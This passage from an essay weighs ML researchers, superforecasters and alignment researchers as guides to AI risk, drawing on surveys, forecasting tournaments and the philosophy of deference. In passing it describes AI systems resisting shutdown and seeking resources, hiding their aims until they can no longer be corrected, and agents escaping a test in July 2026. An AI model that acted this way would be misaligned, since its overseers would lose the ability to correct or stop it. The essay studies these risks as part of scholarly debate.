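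Press surveys are much weaker. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even in a random sample of 103 people, a result of 40% could easily be nine points too high or too low. Readers also can't put any limit on k without knowing how many people received the questions. k could well have been high in October, since Coxon's resignation had just given alarmed researchers an unusually good reason to speak up.

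### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to the AI Impacts surveys on other grounds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that the 2023 survey treated ML researchers as if their work gave them special insight into the future. In their view, asking experts for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how uncertain or varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

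Their own survey ran in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three for each answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
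| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Slightly more researchers worried most about exaggerated claims for AI than about controlling it.

The objection to treating ML researchers as reliable forecasters is sound, and Grace largely accepts it. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and defends them mainly as a correction to the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried. The complaint about variety is weaker, because the survey's results include the full range of answers, from 0% to 100%, as well as the median, so readers can see how much researchers disagree.

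The 3% also doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously, because the question asks for their single greatest worry. As Portfolio notes, someone can consider an extreme risk far from negligible while other problems dominate their everyday concerns. The two surveys rank these concerns in the same order. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

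Still, the results are hard to reconcile completely. If half of all ML researchers believed that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, one would expect more than 3% to name it as their main worry. The samples and the months of the surveys differed, but the most likely explanation is that many researchers write down 10% without believing it in the way they believe that deepfakes will get worse.

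Some respondents may not mean the number they write. Karger and colleagues (2023) first gave one group examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a different format had such a large effect.

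O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also has a non-response problem. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts every survey started, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited. They offered no payment, so people who like thinking about AI's effects on society may have been more willing to answer.

### What ML researchers know about alignment

None of this shows how much ML researchers know about alignment research, which Field tried to measure. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, and 111 replied. Participants rated their familiarity with four terms from alignment research and four from machine learning.

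| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | checking and controlling systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | systems with different goals tend to seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should aim at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
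| Empirical risk minimization | choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | a way of mapping which variables depend directly on which others | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the argument that alignment is hard. A system that makes paper clips and one that cures diseases have different goals, but each is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps people from changing that goal. If the idea is right, a capable system could resist shutdown even if developers never built in a desire for survival.

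The paper's abstract says that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, so the remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher, because some of the 63% had heard of it too.

Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. ML researchers spend much of their time doing something close to choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data, yet 43% of the sample barely recognised the textbook name for this. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them had probably worked this out for themselves or picked it up from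 colleagues.

People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion, a weak link, although the paper's conclusion calls the connection between familiarity and concern strong. The contrast was clearer for the term "scalable oversight". Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

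The alignment researchers in the sample may account for a good part of these links. They knew the vocabulary, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But Field's percentages for careers fit only eight alignment researchers, and the averages fit seven. Most came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. They also knew slightly less standard machine learning than other participants, which fits the suspicion that each group lacks what the other knows, but so few people, mostly from one programme, are not enough to judge a profession by.

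### What happens when they hear the arguments

In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews and turned the most common ones into statements for his survey. These included the claims that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off.

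An objection is more useful to an outsider than a percentage. The claim about switching systems off, for example, assumes that people will notice in time that something is wrong, so a critic who knows the literature would have to explain why a system is unlikely to hide its aims. ML researchers are much better qualified to judge the claim about tools, because it concerns what training produces. About 37% of Field's participants agreed with it.

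Gates also found that ML researchers prefer technical material written by other ML researchers to more philosophical writing. A sympathetic reading is that they want evidence from real systems, which they are good at judging. They may also trust their peers more readily than outsiders, as people in most professions do.

To test whether reading changes minds, Field then had participants rate nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rate the statements again. Three passages warned about technology. One was by Russell, from the essay that also supplied the argument in the AI Impacts survey. Another was by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote mostly about technologies other than AI, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a news article about preventing misuse of AI, served as the comparison. Opinions moved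 slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

This is the right kind of experiment for measuring a learning effect, because the participants didn't choose what to read, but it was too small and too brief to measure much. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Field suggests that people hold settled worldviews that new arguments don't easily change. His data fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if months of study changed many minds and one page changed hardly any. Some readers engaged with the text and rejected it on technical grounds. One objected that a forecast based on extending the lines on a graph ignored the possibility of a plateau, which is a reasonable objection to the argument in the passage but doesn't address better ones.

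### Careers built on progress

ML researchers are a self-selected group, though not selected for worry about alignment. People who dislike a technology rarely make a career of building it. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. If working on AI changed nobody's opinion, people with that view would have to be about a quarter as likely as everyone else to become AI researchers. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries. But Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that found a gap in the same direction within the United States, where 56% of AI experts and 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

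Machine learning researchers may be more hopeful because they know more, but they also have careers to protect. A researcher who concluded that more capable systems were likely to be catastrophic would have to consider that fifteen years of work had made things worse, and explain this to students and funders. Those who do reach that conclusion sometimes move to alignment, so a survey of those who remain won't include them.

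All this would tend to make ML researchers' risk estimates too low. Only their expectation that powerful systems will arrive soon would tend to raise them. Some of their survey answers are more believable because the profession has so much to gain from progress. In AI Impacts' latest round, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, and 34% preferred slower development over the next five years, the same share as preferred faster development.

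### Ignoring a problem on purpose

ML researchers have a defence against the charge that they haven't studied alignment. Experts constantly decide that a subject isn't worth studying. A physicist doesn't need to read the plans for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules it out. An ML researcher might likewise know enough about how training works to see that the feared systems won't appear, or won't have the feared properties. If so, their ignorance of the alignment literature is a result of their expertise, and counting only those who have read it as experts would exclude people who were right to dismiss it.

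The defence is legitimate, but it can't describe the typical ML researcher. Someone who had examined the problem and dismissed it would give a risk estimate close to zero, whereas half of the respondents in December 2024 gave 10% or more. A majority in 2023 also rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. The defence fits the quarter of respondents who gave 1% or less much better, but still only some of them, because 30% of the academics in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem and so couldn't have made a considered judgment about it.

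Those who deliberately set the problem aside often seem to have done so because of timing. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a large AI society in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. This reason is weaker than the physicist's, because no law of nature supports it and the profession keeps revising the forecast. A researcher who ignored alignment in 2016 could cite colleagues' forecast of an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042, so a decision based on having 45 years should be reconsidered now that the forecast leaves only 18.

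## Superforecasters: a forecasting record without technical depth

Superforecasters have a better claim than most ML researchers to skill at predicting when a technology will arrive. They are also the only one of the three groups that selects its members for accurate predictions. But their record covers questions very unlike the difficulty of alignment, and they did worse than specialists on the first AI questions to be resolved.

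### How people become superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in politics and economics. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work together in teams.

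Accuracy here means a low Brier score. In its simplest form, the score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09 on that question, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters, who had placed in the top 2%, typically stayed there the following year, so luck alone probably doesn't explain their accuracy. They were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. They also spent more time revising their forecasts. A statistical model that combined such traits with training and teamwork had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted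 for about 41% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at 1.5% of a group self-selected by interest. They were then selected for accuracy, which is a much better filter than worry or enthusiasm but can still favour an outlook that happens to suit the questions. In a later tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One reason was that many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Choosing people by their results on such questions will tend to produce a group that expects dramatic things not to happen. That expectation is usually right, but it would be disastrous on the one occasion when it was wrong.

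A good Brier score is also weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 0.4%, and one forecaster always says 0.4% while another always says 3%. The second forecaster's average score is worse by only 0.0007. They would typically have to answer about 160 such unrelated questions before the results favoured the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Mistaking a 30% chance for a 60% one worsens the score by over a hundred times as much per question, so selecting on Brier scores removes forecasters who make that kind of error.

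A participant in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* said that the superforecasters' record covers forecasts at most about two years ahead, and that Tetlock doubted whether forecasts much further ahead would be useful.

### The claim that they beat experts

Much of the superforecasters' reputation rests on the claim that they beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) reviewed every study they could find comparing skilled forecasters with experts. They found few, and concluded that the 30% claim was a misconception.

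The figure comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which used a different method to combine each group's forecasts. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. For the Good Judgment Project, the study used the most accurate of about twenty methods. This method took recent forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and a suitable psychological profile, then pushed the combined figure towards 0% or 100%.

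That last step can improve a score without anyone knowing more. When several people each have part of the relevant information, they each hedge, so their average is too cautious. If the average is 70%, doubling its log-odds gives 84%, and if the event happens, the score improves from 0.09 to 0.024. The analysts' forecasts were not adjusted this way. When both groups used a prediction market, they did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' result.

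The winning method didn't represent superforecasters. Tim Oliver, a reader, pointed out under the review that the method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin at first defended their wording, then decided to correct it. A few days later, the company Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Another reader doubted that the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun.

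The rest of the evidence is thin. In the study Leech and Yagudin considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using forecasters and experts together. His first point is fair, but the lack of research on superforecasters also weakens the claim that they are better than experts.

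Leech and Yagudin suspected that subject knowledge helps forecasters more in complex fields like machine learning, though they gave this only a 40% probability. They suggested recruiting competent ML researchers who enjoy forecasting. Their review, which took about two weeks of one person's time, removes the presumption that good generalists beat specialists on the specialists' own subject, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer alignment researchers' estimates.

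### Who took part in the 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' best-known estimate of AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. (The institute's accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.) According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first answered alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups of their own type, and then joined groups that mixed superforecasters with experts. They could revise their answers after each discussion.

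The organisers approached academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They also posted an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who had studied the subject "formally or informally", and encouraged anyone who was unsure to apply. They asked for at least three hours a week for three or four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. An ML researcher with no interest in existential risk was unlikely to see the call and had little reason to apply.

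About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Readers often think this difference explains the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.5 |
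| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |

Extinction here means a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

Attendance at meetups can explain only part of the gap on AI, which is 2.09 in log-odds. The two groups' attendance rates differ by 33 percentage points. For attendance alone to explain the gap, attendees would need to give odds more than 500 times those of otherwise similar people who had never been to a meetup. If their odds were ten times as high, attendance would explain about a third of the gap. But attendance is a crude measure of selection, because the organisers also recruited through organisations working to reduce such risks, whose staff may be just as worried without ever having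 been to a meetup.

Measured in odds, the nuclear specialists' estimates of nuclear risk were almost as far above the superforecasters' as the AI specialists' estimates of AI risk were. The institute says the two groups were closest on nuclear war, but that is true only in percentage points. Nuclear specialists have no special knowledge of AI training methods, so a large part of the AI gap may have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. Perhaps people who expect the world to be fragile choose to study threats to it, or perhaps superforecasters are too quick to dismiss anything that has never happened. The tournament results don't show which explanation is right, but neither depends on how hard alignment is.

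The AI specialists may not have been technical either. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, although he saw only a fraction of the participants. So the experts' 3% is not a reliable guide to the views of alignment researchers or ML researchers.

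### Loose admission and low effort

Several participants later complained about the quality of the forecasting. One, who had apparently been counted as a superforecaster, wrote, "I'm really not". This person said that only about a third of the group joined the discussions, and that one member believed the world could end only if God decided it. Another participant had heard of the tournament from a blog and got in with no qualifications. A third recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

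These accounts come from a handful of people, and disappointed participants are more likely to write about their experience. Another participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Careless answers have little effect on a median if they fall on both sides of it. They would do more to weaken the claim that superforecasters had weighed the arguments and rejected them, because people who barely took part hadn't weighed those arguments.

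In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader gave dropout rates from the tournament of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The same reader suggested that a long forecasting tournament is a natural activity for a superforecaster but an odd one for a specialist, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is a reasonable guess, and a personality test would have been an easy way to check it.

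The background material may also have influenced the answers, possibly raising some and lowering others. It included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One theory is that the experts stayed close to these numbers while the superforecasters, who know about anchoring bias, moved away from them. But a participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought the material had held estimates down. He suspected that many people took the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to look even crazier.

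The format of the question is a more serious worry, since members of the public had given estimates almost a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of about a thousand, far more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

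### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers paid participants for persuading others, and the discussions lasted four months, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

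Their explanation is plausible, but a more charitable one fits the first finding equally well. Someone who thinks a misaligned system will behave well until people can no longer correct it has no reason to expect anything strange in the next two years. Such a person would give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones without being biased. The worried participants' overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, and suggests they spent much of their time with people who agreed with them.

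To reward accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and scored them on those predictions. The people who did best gave lower estimates of every risk, and the superforecasters in the top fifth put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%. Their high scores may not be a good reason to trust them more than the rest, because superforecasters did better than experts on this test only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have already known one another's opinions.

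Low engagement was an obvious possible explanation for the lack of agreement, so the institute tested it in a second study with 22 people. The study brought together domain experts who were worried about AI and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The worried group initially put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives their final estimates as 20% and 0.12%.

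This makes it hard to argue that superforecasters are calm only because nobody has explained the problem to them. They might still become worried after two years of alignment research. The organisers also chose these participants because they disagreed, so the participants were probably harder to persuade than most people.

### What 0.38% says about alignment

In the tournament's written arguments, the teams mostly discussed whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill nearly everyone if it did. They also considered whether it would be misaligned, but this was not a central question. This suggests that the 0.38% figure is not a judgement that alignment is easy, though an outsider could easily read it that way.

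Many of the arguments for a low probability of extinction were about the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that some ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact, while the question defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Another thought that a system pursuing some unrelated goal wouldn't bother to search every small island. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they apply just as well if alignment has failed completely. The superforecasters' median for an AI-caused catastrophe was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. The experts' figure for catastrophe was only about four times the superforecasters'.

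After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. But the second question covered extinction from any cause, which superforecasters had already put at 1% in the tournament without assuming anything about AI. The AI experts' answer on the same assumption was 6%, which also matches their earlier figure for all causes. The change in wording could therefore account for the whole increase, so the increase doesn't prove that doubts about timing had kept the first number low.

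Karger's second study gives better evidence. Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. Powerful AI meant systems that outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, or the population falling by at least half along with a large drop in wellbeing.

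If the sceptics think powerful AI is 90% likely by 2100 and disaster by then is only 0.1% likely, they must expect the first decades of powerful AI to be very safe. Rodriguez's conclusion in the interview, that they weren't confident things would go well and only expected trouble to take longer, can't fully explain those forecasts. Two sceptics could give the same answer in the study for different reasons. One might believe that developers will be able to align the early systems. The other might expect alignment to fail often but governments to contain the damage. If the second puts failure at 30%, they would have to put the chance of irreparable harm after a failure at about 0.4%, since 90% × 30% × 0.4% is roughly 0.1%.

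When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of a hundred new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters' low figures therefore didn't mean they thought the subject unimportant.

### The first results

By the middle of 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

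| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results clearly aren't independent, because they all reflect the fact that language models improved faster than expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the ratios are multiplied as though the results were independent. An outsider should therefore raise their opinion of the experts' judgement about AI progress, but only slightly.

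The climate questions are a reason for further caution. The experts had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the generalists did, but they were closer to the truth in AI and further from it in climate technology. Perhaps people who go into a field tend to be optimistic about how fast it will progress, and AI happened to progress quickly.

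*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, so combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two groups.

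The institute had hoped to use these scores to find out whose long-range forecasts to trust, but people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-run risks. The tournament therefore doesn't support claims that the best forecasters are worried or unworried about AI. The result is weaker than it sounds, though, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and pushes the measured correlation towards zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

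None of the 38 results was a test of alignment. A model's reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics doesn't show whether it would pursue what its developers intend once they could no longer correct it. The superforecasters were wrong about how soon capable systems would exist, which should lower confidence in the part of their risk estimate that depends on timing. They could correct that error without changing their view of alignment. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most left their forecasts unchanged.

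More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The second study includes a question more useful for alignment, which is whether an independent body will conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics put the chance of that by 2030 at about 1%, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 did some of what worries people about such models, though escaping from a test falls far short of surviving every attempt to shut them down.

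### A question that isolates alignment

Outsiders would have learned more about alignment from the tournament if the forecasters had estimated each part of the risk separately. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already done this for his own estimate. He split the path to disaster into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
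|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |

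Only the third step is about alignment difficulty. The probabilities of the four steps multiply to 13.5%. A forecaster who accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third step but halved each of the other three would get 1.7%, an eighth of his figure, while agreeing with him about alignment. The experts' median probability of AI extinction was also about eight times the superforecasters'.

A separate question about the third step would have removed this ambiguity. Superforecasters would still have found it hard to answer, because they would have had to compare the difficulty of two engineering tasks, one of which nobody has done.

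Breaking a forecast into steps can bias the result. One tournament participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's scheme, and he suspected that the scheme itself pulled people towards 5%. People tend to give a step a probability near 50% when they can't picture it clearly, and five steps at 55% each multiply to about 5%, whatever the subject. The estimates for the individual steps would therefore be more useful than their product.

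### Accurate forecasters who are more worried

A forecasting team called Samotsvety and the combined forecasts of the website Metaculus, which also have good records, both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster in the tournament did. A participant in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that both were among the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out after his 2023 forecasting contest because they had done well repeatedly or otherwise seemed to have real skill.

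The participant who noticed this acknowledged being more worried than most, and warned that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities. Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. Its estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, a much bigger change than the institute found when it asked its own participants again.

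Forecasters with good records can give estimates higher than 0.38%, as Samotsvety's members did. But it isn't clear from those estimates whether the members became worried by studying AI or chose to study it because they were already worried.

People called "superforecasters" also vary in performance more than the label suggests. Leech and Yagudin mention that in the CSET Foretell tournament, a team that included Yagudin had a relative score four times better than that of the team of designated top forecasters. Someone who wants to defer to people with good records therefore has to choose among them, and the choice matters for AI.

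### Politics, technology and base rates

The best argument for consulting superforecasters about AI is that a takeover would be a political and military event as well as a technical one, and superforecasters earned their title largely on questions about politics. A misaligned system that tried to seize power would face armies, intelligence agencies and perhaps rival AI systems. One of the tournament's teams pointed out that the United States, Russia, China, India and others would all have reasons to stop it. An ML researcher can estimate what a model will be able to do next year, but may know very little about how governments respond to threats or how long it takes to build a weapon.

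However, superforecasters usually start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened), which is hard to do here because no system has ever been more capable than every person. They can still choose a category of similar cases, but the answer depends almost entirely on which one they choose. The risk looks small if they group AI with other technologies that enthusiasts oversold, and much larger if they group it with arrivals of more capable competitors.

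McCluskey found that many superforecasters had chosen the first category. They suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. He thought this was an understandable mistake for someone who followed AI through the news, since people had been overpromising for about 75 years. One superforecaster was doubtful because he believed nobody knew how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. The superforecaster then came to think the problem might be solvable, which a specialist could have told him at the start.

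News readers also have a rough idea of how elections and wars work, which helps generalists forecast politics. In 2022 few of them had a similar idea of how developers train a language model. Technical knowledge therefore probably helps more in forecasting AI than politics, as Leech and Yagudin suspected. The only direct evidence so far, however, is the experts' modest lead on four AI results.

The argument from politics is sound, but it applies to what happens after alignment has failed. Superforecasters may well be better than alignment researchers at judging whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time, or whether companies would deploy one that had failed its tests. But an excellent record on elections and a good knowledge of military history are of little help in judging whether training can produce a system that keeps doing what its developers intend.

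## Which group, if any, deserves deference

Each of the three groups is good at part of the problem, so an outsider who wants a single estimate has to decide whom to follow and how far. Philosophers who study disagreement treat this as a matter of degree. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with complete deference. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, a layperson who defers to her completely also says 60%. A layperson who knows something relevant that she doesn't should instead ask what she would say if she knew it too. In symbols,

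P(H | forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X)

where P is the layperson's probability, P′ is the forecaster's, H is the claim in question and X is the layperson's extra information.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since it would mean believing a forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants. He thinks people should usually trust an adviser according to how likely they thought the adviser was, before they considered the disputed question, to be right in such a dispute. He offers no general method for judging this likelihood, because it depends on the subject. The argument over whom to believe about alignment is mostly about how to judge it, and people have given five answers.

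### Defer to those who have studied the problem

1. People who have studied a question closely are more likely to be right about it than people who haven't.
2. Alignment researchers have studied alignment more closely than anyone else.
3. Outsiders should therefore adopt alignment researchers' estimates.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Luisa Rodriguez said she had expected to prefer the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. When their estimates came out below her own, she wanted to give the domain experts more weight, which made her suspicious of herself.

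Close study of a question makes people more likely to be right only if the literature leads towards the truth and they hadn't already settled on an answer before they began. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, although most philosophers of religion are believers. He largely discounts their belief because of who goes into the field, even though his essay argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally qualified, and far less than an expert's.

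He also gives the best defence of the experts, which is that anyone who dismisses a group as biased has to show that the alternative is better. Drug companies want favourable results, but they know a great deal about drugs, and favourable results are easier to get for a drug that works. This is a good reason to prefer alignment researchers' estimate to a reader's guess. It is a much weaker reason to prefer it to the estimate of ML researchers, who also know a lot and didn't enter their field out of worry.

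### Defer to the wider technical field

1. The people who best understand a technology are the best judges of its dangers.
2. ML researchers best understand how AI systems work.
3. Outsiders should therefore adopt ML researchers' estimates.

Aaron Scher of MIRI relied on this argument when he quoted the ML researchers' median on television. Critics who object when newspapers quote only safety researchers rely on it too.

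Understanding today's technology may not be enough to judge its successors. Lewis imagines someone asking in the early 1940s whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming. Explosives specialists would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes, because the answer depended on nuclear physics. If the behaviour of very capable systems depends on something that current training runs don't reveal, ML researchers may be in the same position as the explosives specialists.

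But a small group that thinks the main profession has missed something is usually wrong, and a layperson in 1942 would have struggled to tell the physicists from cranks. Lewis suggests watching who persuades whom when the two groups talk, and which side a third party favours after hearing from both. The American and German governments both took the physicists seriously. On alignment, these tests slightly favour the alignment researchers. AI companies employ people from both groups and pay for alignment teams, though such teams also help a company's reputation. When Severin Field gave ML researchers short warnings to read, their opinions moved towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance.

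### Defer to those with a forecasting record

1. Outsiders should trust people whose forecasts have proved accurate.
2. Accuracy on short-term questions carries over to questions like alignment.
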